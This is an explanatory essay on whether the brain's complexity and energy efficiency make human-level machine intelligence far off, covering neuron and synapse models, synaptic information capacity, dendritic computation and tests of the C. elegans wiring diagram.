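# Brain simulation and brain efficiency as obstacles to machine intelligence

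## What is the argument that the brain is too complex and too efficient to match?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. This definition is not official, and people disagree a good deal about what "nearly" means. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gives two examples of such work, which are writing code that solves a complex software problem within an hour of reading its description, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average peer reviewer.

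Some people argue that AGI is far off because it would have to match the human brain. The brain has tens of billions of cells constantly exchanging electrical and chemical signals, and it runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb. They think that nobody can copy anything so complex, and that no machine can do the same work on so little power. If they are right, forecasts of AGI within a few years are badly wrong.

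The argument depends heavily on the difference between copying a brain and matching its abilities. A machine that matches a brain has to do the same tasks, but unlike a copy, it doesn't have to work the same way inside. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares today's AI models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of a bird's muscles and feathers. Aeroplanes show that a machine can match an animal's ability without copying the animal, but they prove nothing about brains, since intelligence might be harder to achieve by another route than flight was.

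### The copying form

- C1. The human brain is the only general intelligence anyone knows of.
- C2. To build a machine equal to it, people must either copy the brain or understand how it works.
- C3. Copying or understanding the brain takes more information than anyone can gather or process.
- Conclusion: a machine equal to the brain is far off.

Few people dispute C1 outright, though it has less force than it once had. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, says that large language models (programs such as ChatGPT, trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) already surpass people in many cognitive tasks. Doing many tasks well is not the same as general intelligence, but brains are no longer the only things that can hold a conversation.

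The evidence supports C3 as a description of the present. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* says that a complete map of the connections in a human brain is far beyond current technical and economic means. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, even in a worm with about 300 neurons. A summary of the same survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that current knowledge of how the brain processes information is extremely limited.

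But the conclusion follows only if C3 stays true for a long time, and not all of the people closest to the work expect it to. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists now regard a digital copy of a human brain as likely a few decades away. That may count as "far off", but it does not mean never.

C2, the premise that connects brains to machines, faces a more direct challenge from machine learning. Engineers set up a large network and run it on examples while an automatic procedure adjusts it until the outputs improve, so they don't have to write out the steps by which the program does its job. Carlsmith describes this as turning computation and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". If training can produce general abilities as well as narrow ones, people can build the machine without copying or understanding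 the brain.

A defender can fairly reply that training itself requires some understanding, for instance of how learning works. But this reply changes the meaning of "understanding", and the argument works only if C2 and C3 are both true in the same sense of the word. If C2 requires only a grasp of a few general principles, the defender has to show that even those principles are out of reach, and they may take far less information than a map of every cell. If C3 is about the full detail of a brain, the defender has to show that a builder needs that detail.

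### The efficiency form

- E1. The brain does its work on about 20 watts and on little data.
- E2. Machines need far more energy and far more data to do the same work.
- E3. This gap will hold machines back.
- Conclusion: a machine equal to the brain is far off.

"Data" here means experience to learn from. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than developers use to train a language model.

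Stiefel and Coggan (2023) make the energy half of the argument in a peer-reviewed paper, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They focus on machines more intelligent than people, but extend the claim to any AGI built on present-day chips. They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to model a mouse brain in biological detail. Its simulation of 10 million cortical neurons used about 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity. Scaled up to the number of neurons in a human brain, the simulation would use 2.7 gigawatts, while Stiefel and Coggan put the brain's own power use at 12 watts. After adjusting for the simulation's slow speed, they conclude that computers are 2.7 × 10^13 times less efficient than brains. (Their own power figures give a ratio about four times smaller, which matters little at this scale.) By their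 estimate, a machine three times as capable as one person would need roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

However, Stiefel and Coggan measured the energy needed to imitate neurons in detail on ordinary computers. They agree that a machine need not reproduce the biology, and they allow a saving of perhaps a thousandfold for leaving the biological detail out, but they insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out" whatever the design. Their version of the efficiency form therefore takes its largest number from the copying form. It also assumes that nobody can get the brain's results with much less computation than a detailed model of the brain requires, which they assert more than they show. A version that did not rely on copying would compare the energy a working AI system uses on some task with the energy a person uses on the same task.

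The plausibility of E3 also depends on the size of the gap. A machine that needed a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, less than a tenth of what the mouse-cortex model drew. It would be expensive to run, but it could still be built. A gap of 10^13 would rule out such a machine. So one can fully accept E1 and E2, and find the brain's efficiency astonishing, without accepting that machine intelligence is far off.

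Each premise raises questions that evidence can address, some of them about biology and others about machines.

| Premise | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| C1: the brain is the only known general intelligence | Do complexity and efficiency show that machine intelligence is far off? |
| C2: equalling it requires copying or understanding it | Do complexity and efficiency show that machine intelligence is far off? |
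| C3: that takes more information than anyone can gather or process | How do single neurons and synapses process information? Does a complete wiring diagram explain what a brain does? How much information must be collected to copy a human brain? How much computing does a faithful simulation need? |
| E1 and E2: the brain needs little energy and data, machines far more | How energy-efficient is the brain compared with computers? How much data does the brain need to learn? |
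| E3: the gap will hold machines back | Do complexity and efficiency show that machine intelligence is far off? What do brain-based forecasts say about when AGI will arrive? |

### Neurons, spikes, synapses and FLOP/s

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals, and Carlsmith gives the textbook account of how it works. Branches called dendrites receive signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries signals away from the cell body. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon.

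The axon splits at its far end into branches that reach other cells at junctions called synapses. At a typical synapse, a narrow gap separates the two cells. An arriving spike can cause the sending side to release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross the gap and raise or lower the voltage of the receiving neuron. Modellers often represent the size of this effect as a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the history of activity on both sides, a process called plasticity.

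Neurons also release neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Some neurons have direct electrical connections, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may contribute to the brain's work as well as maintain it. A plain connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, shows none of this. Researchers have had such a map for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986.

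The usual unit for computers is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers held in a form like scientific notation. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. A V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote, performs around 10^14 FLOP/s. The number of FLOP/s needed to match a brain is the amount of arithmetic per second that would let a computer do what the brain does, given the right software, whether or not neurons themselves do arithmetic. Carlsmith tentatively concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough. Stiefel and Coggan doubt that the unit suits nervous systems at all. A count of operations also leaves out memory and the speed at which data moves between parts of a machine, either of which may limit a machine before arithmetic does.

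### How firmly the basic numbers are known

The standard count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men who died between the ages of 50 and 71. The study counted cell nuclei carrying a protein typical of neurons and found an average of 86.1 billion. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) calculates that, with so small a sample, the true average for men could lie anywhere between about 73 and 99 billion. The only other study Goriely could find used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84, and it points to an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. The women's brains were lighter, but the heavier brains among those five did not have more neurons.

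Lent (2025), whose group had counted the neurons in the women's brains, defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He stresses how hard it is to obtain and study human brains after death, but he too recommends caution in using such estimates. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* offers some independent support. It describes counts in four Danish brains by another method, which samples intact tissue, and considers the 2009 totals, excluding the cerebellum at the back of the brain, to be within the normal range. Even on Goriely's reading, the uncertainty is less than a factor of two, and neither form of the argument would change if the brain had 60 billion neurons or 100 billion.

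No one has counted the synapses in the human brain, so researchers work from averages. Scientific American gives a total of about 100 trillion (10^14), while Aberlin's *Special Delivery* gives a quadrillion (10^15). The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists the human total as still to be determined. With 86 billion neurons, the first estimate implies about a thousand synapses per neuron and the second more than ten thousand.

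Synapse density gives a rough check on estimates of the brain's total number of synapses. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses in each cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. At that density, an entire brain of 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres would hold between 7 × 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. The real total is probably lower, because much of the brain is white matter, which is mostly axons and has few synapses. This is consistent with the usual range, but that range spans a factor of ten, which matters to anyone who has to store or simulate every synapse.

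The estimate of the brain's power use is firmer. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, gives 20 watts, and notes that the brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but 20% of its metabolic load. Other estimates range from 12 watts (Stiefel and Coggan) to 15 to 25 watts (*Human Brain/Cloud Interface*). All of these figures are for the whole brain, including the energy it uses to keep its cells alive. Hard thinking adds little to them, since the extra energy used when brain activity changes is often less than 5% of the resting level, according to *The restless brain*.

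### Simulation and emulation

People who build digital brains distinguish simulation from emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues define a *simulation* as a model that produces the same outputs as the original from the same inputs, but does not necessarily reproduce what happens inside. An *emulation* produces those outputs because it has the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

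Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A diary contains too little information to identify the brain that produced it, because a great many different brains could have written the same pages.

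This strongly supports C3 where the aim is to copy a particular person, but it matters much less for AGI, since a system can review scientific papers well without anyone's childhood memories. The example also suggests a possible difficulty for matching, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect a model that has learned only the patterns in its training text to fail in novel situations, which general intelligence has to handle.

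Writers use "simulation" in different senses, which can mislead. In the Allen Institute's article, Schons calls large language models brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour. Asimov Press says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. They do not disagree about the facts. Neuroscientists often call any running computer model of neural tissue a simulation, whether or not it is faithful. The sections that follow use this wider sense, which includes whole-brain emulation as one demanding kind of simulation.

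Zanichelli and colleagues set out five minimum conditions for an emulation:

- it covers approximately all the neurons;
- an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses, constrains it;
- it represents the diversity of cell types;
- its neurons are at least point neurons, meaning units that can fire but have no internal shape;
- it runs at the timescale of spikes.

For a "whole brain", the report requires at least 90% of the neurons, while the web edition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A model that meets all five conditions is only a candidate and may still represent the brain poorly. Researchers have to measure its accuracy separately, against the living brain.

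Schons, who co-wrote the report, proposes stricter requirements in his own guide for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. Each neuron has many compartments, so that its shape matters. Connections form and disappear, neuromodulator systems interact, and the digital brain has a virtual body. He offers this as a working definition because no official one exists. His list requires much more than the five minimum conditions, and how much of the extra detail a model needs depends on what a single neuron does with the signals it receives.

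## How do single neurons and synapses process information?

Many brain models treat a neuron as adding up its inputs and firing when the total gets high enough. Real neurons do roughly that, but they are living cells with many working parts, and neuroscientists disagree about which parts matter. Zanichelli and colleagues describe experts as divided over whether a faithful emulation can stop at whole neurons or must include individual molecules and the shapes they take. The evidence is strong at some scales and thin at others, and is easiest to follow from the molecules upwards.

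### Ion channels and the Hodgkin-Huxley model

Spikes depend on ion channels, which are proteins with a pore that lets particular charged atoms through. Many of them open or close depending on the voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals raise the voltage a little, sodium channels open and sodium flows in. That raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels. Within about a millisecond, the sodium channels shut and slower potassium channels open, so potassium flows out and the voltage falls back.

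Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley turned this account into equations in 1952, using measurements on the giant axon of the squid. In their model, the current that charges the membrane is the incoming current minus whatever escapes through the channels:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is the current from synapses or an electrode. The three subtracted terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a steady leak. Each g is the conductance when every channel of that kind is open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. A sodium channel behaves as if it had three gates of type m and one of type h, and current flows only when all four are open, so the sodium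 term contains m³h. Each of these three variables has its own equation, for example dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m, where α and β are the rates at which closed gates open and open gates close at voltage V.

Nobody seriously disputes the Hodgkin-Huxley account of how spikes arise, and modellers extend it to other neurons by adding a term for each further kind of channel. It is less clear whether a brain simulation needs it. *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware* describes Eugene Izhikevich's comparison of 11 models of spiking neurons. Only the Hodgkin-Huxley model produced all the firing properties on his list while also having parts that corresponded to something in the cell. But simpler models, including Izhikevich's own, can reproduce those properties too, so a simulation that aims only to produce the right spikes may not need channels at all. A simulation that includes them has to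 specify which kinds each stretch of membrane contains, and how many.

The idea that a spike is all-or-nothing needs some qualification. *Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission* (Zbili and Debanne, 2019) reviews evidence that a spike's height and width depend on the cell's voltage before it fires, and that these differences change how strongly the spike affects the next cell. Researchers first found this effect in invertebrates and later in mammals. Models in which neurons exchange only spike times omit it.

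A few people think that even ion channels are too coarse a level to simulate. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematicians can grasp truths no algorithm could reach, so the brain must use physics that a computer cannot simulate. With Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, he proposed that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells, where many molecules would have to share a single quantum state. If they are right, no ordinary simulation of a brain could be faithful, however detailed. Max Tegmark, a physicist, objected in *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000) that the brain is too warm and crowded to sustain such a state. He calculated that its surroundings would destroy it in about 10^-13 seconds, whereas neurons need a thousandth of a second or more to do anything. Hameroff and two colleagues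 replied with an estimate of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, which closes much of the gap but is still shorter than a spike. Nobody has shown that neurons compute with shared quantum states, so the proposal gives little reason to expect ordinary simulations to fail.

### Synapses and plasticity

A spike that arrives at a synapse often releases no neurotransmitter. Release is random, and at a weak synapse its probability may be as low as one in ten. A synapse's strength depends on factors including how likely release is, how much transmitter is released, and how many receptors are on the receiving side.

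Plasticity changes these ingredients. In long-term potentiation, which researchers have studied most in the hippocampus (a region needed to form new memories of facts), a burst of activity leaves a synapse stronger for hours or longer. In a widely used rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse strengthens when the sending cell repeatedly helps make the receiving cell fire. In later versions, the synapse weakens if the receiving cell fires first. Much briefer changes occur during a rapid series of spikes, when some synapses become more effective and others quickly weaken.

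Experience changes synapses, but the exact rules for these changes are not established and may well differ between kinds of synapse. A simulation with fixed synaptic strengths could reproduce some of a brain's activity over a short period, but simulating a brain that learns also requires these rules.

### How much information does a synapse hold?

If a synapse stores information in its strength, the amount it can store depends on how precisely plasticity can set that strength. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured this precision in the rat hippocampus by comparing naturally occurring pairs of synapses that one axon makes on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same spikes and belong to the same receiving cell, so perfectly precise plasticity would make them equally strong, and any difference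 between them measures its imprecision.

Bartol and colleagues estimated synaptic strength from the volume of spine heads, which correlates strongly with it. Spines are tiny knobs on the dendrite where most excitatory synapses in this region sit. The team reconstructed every spine in a block of tissue 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and, with some extra pairs from two other animals, had 17 pairs to compare. The median variation within a pair (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 8.3%, compared with 39% for spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites.

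The largest spine head in the whole sample had 60 times the volume of the smallest. That range fits about 26 distinct sizes if an ideal observer must be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Picking out one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, the figure people usually quote. If the observer must tell them apart 76% of the time, the range fits 23 sizes, which gives 4.5 bits.

It is surprising that such unreliable synapses have such precise sizes. Bartol and colleagues suggest that the cell averages over many spikes. If each spike releases transmitter with probability p, the number of spikes needed to bring the relative variation down to CV is

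n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

With p = 0.1 and CV = 0.083, n is about 1,300 spikes, which takes nearly 22 minutes at one spike per second. With p = 0.5, n is about 145 spikes, or two and a half minutes. So the 4.7 bits describe a setting that a synapse reaches slowly and that nobody could read from a single spike.

Later work has revised the figure, and no single number of bits per synapse applies to the whole brain. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the main block of tissue with a method that accounts for how often each size occurs. They found 24 sizes, give or take about 5, and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. This is close to the original result but doesn't independently confirm it, because the tissue was the same. Other synapses seem to hold much less. In *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction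 of Long-Term Potentiation*, Samavat and colleagues (2022) found only 5 sizes, or 2 bits, for synapses in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. This rose to 10 sizes, or 3 bits, within half an hour of long-term potentiation.

Work on the mouse visual cortex raises the possibility that much of the variation in synapse size stores no information. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, measured 1,960 synapses between cells of one type and found that their sizes fit two overlapping groups well, one small and one large. In 160 cases, exactly two synapses connected the same two cells, and these tended to be both small or both large. But within a group, the exact size of one synapse did not help predict the size of its partner. Perhaps experience switches a synapse between two settings, which would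 store 1 bit, and the rest of the variation is mostly random drift.

Dorkenwald and colleagues are rightly tentative about this, because their test for two distinct peaks only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the peaks disappeared when they included synapses from cells of unknown type. They also mention that the finer variation could come from plasticity that responds to local signals within a dendrite. That would fit the close match Bartol and colleagues found, since their paired synapses were near each other.

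All of these figures come from rodents, and human synapses differ from rodent ones in some ways. *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release* (Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues, 2016) reports 6.2 release sites per active zone in humans and 1.6 in rats, at synapses from pyramidal cells (the cortex's main excitatory neurons) to fast-firing inhibitory cells.

The number of distinguishable synapse sizes also doesn't establish how much a brain can remember. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats such counts as upper bounds, because a network also has to retrieve what it stores, using only spikes. However, *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* finds that, in a simplified model of memory, groups of synapses can jointly hold information that can't be read from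 any single synapse.

The dispute between 1 bit and 4.7 bits matters less for simulation than it might seem, because either amount fits in one byte of computer memory. The rest of the synapse's state, such as its release probability and short-term changes, is harder to represent, and a single strength value leaves it out.

### Are memories also stored inside cells?

The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed in 1894 that memories lie in synapses, and *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* describes this as the general belief today. Experiments support the idea. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* reports that training made the synapses on hippocampal cells more varied, and that animals learned worse when experimenters blocked this change. Such experiments show that learning needs synapses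 to change, but not that everything an animal remembers is in its synapses.

One reason for doubt is that synapses keep changing. The number of receptors at a synapse fluctuates, which can blur or erase a stored strength unless the cell uses energy to correct it. Spines change size even when experimenters block neural activity. Yet some memories last for decades. Defenders of the standard view can reply that a memory spread over many synapses may survive changes in each of them, or that synapses have a few stable states underlying these fluctuations, as Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect.

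The psychologist C. Randy Gallistel has a different objection. Animals remember quantities, such as how long they waited for food or how far they walked from the nest, and calculate with them. He argues that the brain must store these numbers in a form that later computation can read. The strength of a synapse is poorly suited to this, because many different histories can produce the same strength. Gallistel proposes that cells store numbers in molecules, perhaps in something like the way DNA and RNA carry sequences.

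The most striking evidence for memory inside cells comes from Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum. In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained these cells in ferrets by stimulating the fibres that feed into them and then, after a fixed delay, delivering a second signal. The cells learned to pause their firing at a time that matched the delay, which could be hundreds of milliseconds. The researchers concluded that the timing mechanism lies within the Purkinje cell, because they had stimulated its immediate inputs directly, without any time pattern that could mark the delay, and the timed response survived when they used drugs to block nearby inhibitory cells. This conflicts with the usual explanation, in which a network of other neurons supplies the timing and the Purkinje cell only adjusts its synapses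 to select the right moment.

This is hard to reconcile with a model in which learning only changes synaptic strengths. But it is far from establishing Gallistel's proposal, because a timer inside a cell could consist of slow chemical reactions next to the synapse and need not store a number in a code that other processes can read. The result also concerns only one kind of cell and one simple kind of learning. If such timers turned out to be common, a faithful simulation would have to represent the internal chemistry of the cells that have them. A machine that only has to match the brain's abilities would not need to represent that chemistry, because an ordinary computer can store a duration in a few bytes.

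### The neuron as a point

Most large simulations ignore nearly all of this detail. Their usual building block is a point neuron called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a single voltage:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

Without input, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value V_rest at a speed set by the time constant τ. An input current I pushes the voltage up, and the membrane's resistance R determines how far. The equation doesn't generate spikes by itself, so the modeller adds a rule that when V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back to a reset value.

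Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −50, and resets to −70, with τ = 20 milliseconds and R = 100 megohms. A steady current of 0.3 nanoamps would eventually raise the voltage by R × I = 30 millivolts, to −40. On the way up, with t in milliseconds,

V(t) = −70 + 30 (1 − e^(−t/20))

The voltage reaches −50 when 1 − e^(−t/20) = 2/3, so t = 20 × ln 3 ≈ 22 milliseconds. Then the neuron fires and the climb starts again, which gives about 45 spikes per second. With half the current, the voltage levels off at −55 and the neuron never fires.

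Like real neurons, this model adds up inputs over a short window and responds only above a threshold. It replaces the gates of the Hodgkin-Huxley model with one rule. It also assumes that an input has the same effect wherever it arrives on the cell, but the evidence is against this.

### What dendrites add

A neuron's dendrites have their own voltage-sensitive channels, so they do more than pass signals to the cell body. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* describes the cell's output spike as the last step in a cascade of nonlinear operations, meaning that their results are more than weighted sums of the inputs.

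Researchers often use exclusive-or to test what a unit can do beyond adding. The output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on, and off otherwise. A point neuron that sums its inputs and fires above a positive threshold θ can't do this, whatever the strengths of the inputs. Let the inputs contribute a and b. Each has to trigger the neuron alone, so a > θ and b > θ. But then a + b > θ, so the neuron also fires when both are on.

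In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) recorded from the dendrites of pyramidal neurons in human cortex kept alive outside the body. They discovered calcium spikes that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and smaller when the input was stronger. A dendrite with this property can respond to either of two inputs alone but not respond when both arrive together.

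The recordings established the unusual calcium spikes, but Gidon and colleagues demonstrated exclusive-or in a computer model fitted to those recordings. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the cell body in that model still fired when one or both inputs were on. So the dendrite computed exclusive-or, but the cell did not send the result to other cells.

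Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, produced exclusive-or at the cell body in models of human neurons with three different shapes. Two strong inputs together held the dendrite's voltage so high that it could no longer spike, and this block spread to the cell body. They ran three of their set-ups 20 times each with randomly timed input, and the full exclusive-or pattern appeared in at least 18 runs of each. When all the synapses in a pathway fired at the same instant, the computation failed completely because the voltage fell back too soon. The models contain only excitatory synapses, and Li and colleagues say that experiments on living neurons still have to confirm the effect.

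Matthew Larkum, one of Gidon's co-authors, is also cautious. In a news item from ECN, a Berlin neuroscience network, he says that researchers don't know how these dendrites behave when the whole brain is active, and that almost nothing is known about them in species other than humans and rodents. Dendrites can do more than add, but it is unknown whether people's brains rely on exclusive-or in single cells.

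### How complex is a whole neuron?

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how complex a whole neuron is. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a neuron would fire given the spikes arriving at its synapses. These networks consist of layers of simple units, and each layer processes the output of the one before, so the number of layers a network needs is a rough measure of how complex its task is.

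A network with one hidden unit, meaning one unit between input and output, was enough to reproduce the behavior of an integrate-and-fire neuron. For a large pyramidal cell from rat cortex, the researchers tried many ordinary networks without success before getting a good fit from a network designed to handle patterns in time, with seven layers of 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage on new inputs. The peer-reviewed version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, from 2021, reports that five to eight layers are needed.

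Most of that depth came from NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed them from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough. NMDA receptors are channels at synapses that pass much current only if transmitter is present and the local voltage is already high, because at low voltage a magnesium ion plugs the pore. In the formula that Li and colleagues use, about 1.6% of the receptor's conductance is available at −70 millivolts and about 26% at −30. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses over the past tens of milliseconds.

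Beniaguev and colleagues say that cortical networks are potentially more powerful than people had assumed. But the cell they imitated was itself a detailed computer model, and imitating everything a cell can do may take much more computation than the brain gets out of it. Predicting the voltage on each transistor in a pocket calculator, for example, takes far more arithmetic than the sums the calculator does. The result therefore doesn't show that every neuron does as much useful computation as a deep network, or that the brain is far more powerful than a count of its neurons suggests.

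How deep a network is needed to model a neuron depends on how much of the neuron's behaviour it has to match. *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts that Poirazi and Mel (2003) needed only two layers to predict the output of a pyramidal neuron, and that earlier studies of this kind tried to predict the average firing rate over time. Beniaguev and colleagues' model had to predict the timing of spikes to the millisecond. Their deeper network is the more accurate model if the brain depends on exact timing, but if the brain mostly uses firing rates, much of the extra depth goes into detail that doesn't affect other neurons. The inputs in their experiment were also random, and a living neuron may only ever receive a small part of that range.

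The number of layers also depends on the kind of network used to imitate the neuron, and another kind of model might capture the same cell with less computation. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is required. His own estimates concern the level of detail that would be enough to reproduce the brain's performance on tasks, which may be much less than the full behaviour of each cell.

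None of this proves that point neurons are accurate enough to copy a brain. Nobody has shown that the brain makes no use of its dendrites' abilities, so a simulation without dendrites might leave out something important. Dendrites are less of an obstacle to a machine that only has to match the brain's abilities. Three connected point neurons can compute exclusive-or, and the networks that imitated the pyramidal cell also consisted of simple units. A machine may need more units than the brain has neurons, but simple units can carry out the same kinds of computation as complex neurons.

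Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle which details are necessary. They propose starting with the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, collecting structural, activity and molecular data from the same individuals, and then finding out which details a model needs to behave like the animal.

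## Does a complete wiring diagram explain what a brain does?

The worm *C. elegans* offers the simplest test, because it has only 302 neurons and researchers have had its connectome since 1986. Nobody has yet built a convincing digital worm, which suggests that a wiring diagram isn't enough to reproduce a nervous system. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain.

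Nobody has built a digital worm in the forty years since researchers mapped the worm's wiring, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that a wiring diagram is not enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation of any kind, and for much of those forty years nobody could record from many of the worm's neurons at once or activate chosen ones. The 1986 map also combined data from five worms, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. But researchers have since tested the wiring diagram directly, and it performed poorly.

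### Digital worms

The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011 and aims to simulate the whole animal, from its ion channels to its movements. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team had to estimate the rest from similar channels in other species. The digital worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to anything it senses.

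BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds the missing feedback. It models 136 of the worm's neurons with realistic shapes and 14 kinds of ion channel, and its simulated body zigzags towards a chemical as a real worm does. The developers could check only five of those neurons against electrical recordings. They set the properties of the others by grouping similar neurons, and adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled recordings from living worms. BAAIWorm therefore shows that this wiring can produce worm-like activity with some choice of values for the neurons and synapses, but not that the wiring determines those values or that a real worm has them.

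### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. In 113 worms, they switched on one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

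A signal can reach a neuron by indirect routes, so these responses can't be compared directly with synapse counts. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the network from the connectome and stimulated the simulated neurons in the same way. Pairs with larger predicted responses did tend to have larger real ones, but overall the simulation's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

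One possible reason is that a connectome doesn't show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. To test this, the researchers used a fitting procedure to set the strength and sign of every known connection. The agreement improved but was still poor. Then they repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't properly release certain chemicals outside their synapses. Signals in the mutants matched the wiring somewhat better, which suggests that in normal worms some signals travel by routes that aren't in the connectome.

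The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would barely respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, and in the mutants the responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate entirely outside the synapses, and they think the true number is higher.

These worms were not quite normal, because the researchers had to hold them still and the genetic changes had slowed their movement to a fifth of the usual speed or less. Signals that spread by diffusion may also matter more in an animal a millimetre long than in a large brain. These caveats don't show that the worm's connectome is enough to predict its activity, but they make it risky to assume that human brains depend on such signals to the same extent.

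### Signals that a wiring diagram leaves out

The chemicals that the mutants failed to release include neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids. Neuropeptides can drift through the fluid between cells and affect any neuron with a matching receptor, even if no synapse connects it to the cell that released them. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have so far matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them.

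Many neuropeptides act as neuromodulators, as do dopamine and serotonin. A neuromodulator can make a neuron easier to excite or strengthen some of its synapses, so the same circuit can behave differently when the animal is hungry, frightened or asleep. Some of the signals that Randi and colleagues measured outside the synapses took less than a second, although people usually think of these effects as slow. A peptide can also reverse the effect of a connection. One of the worm's temperature-sensing neurons releases a transmitter that should inhibit its partner, but excites the partner instead because it also releases peptides.

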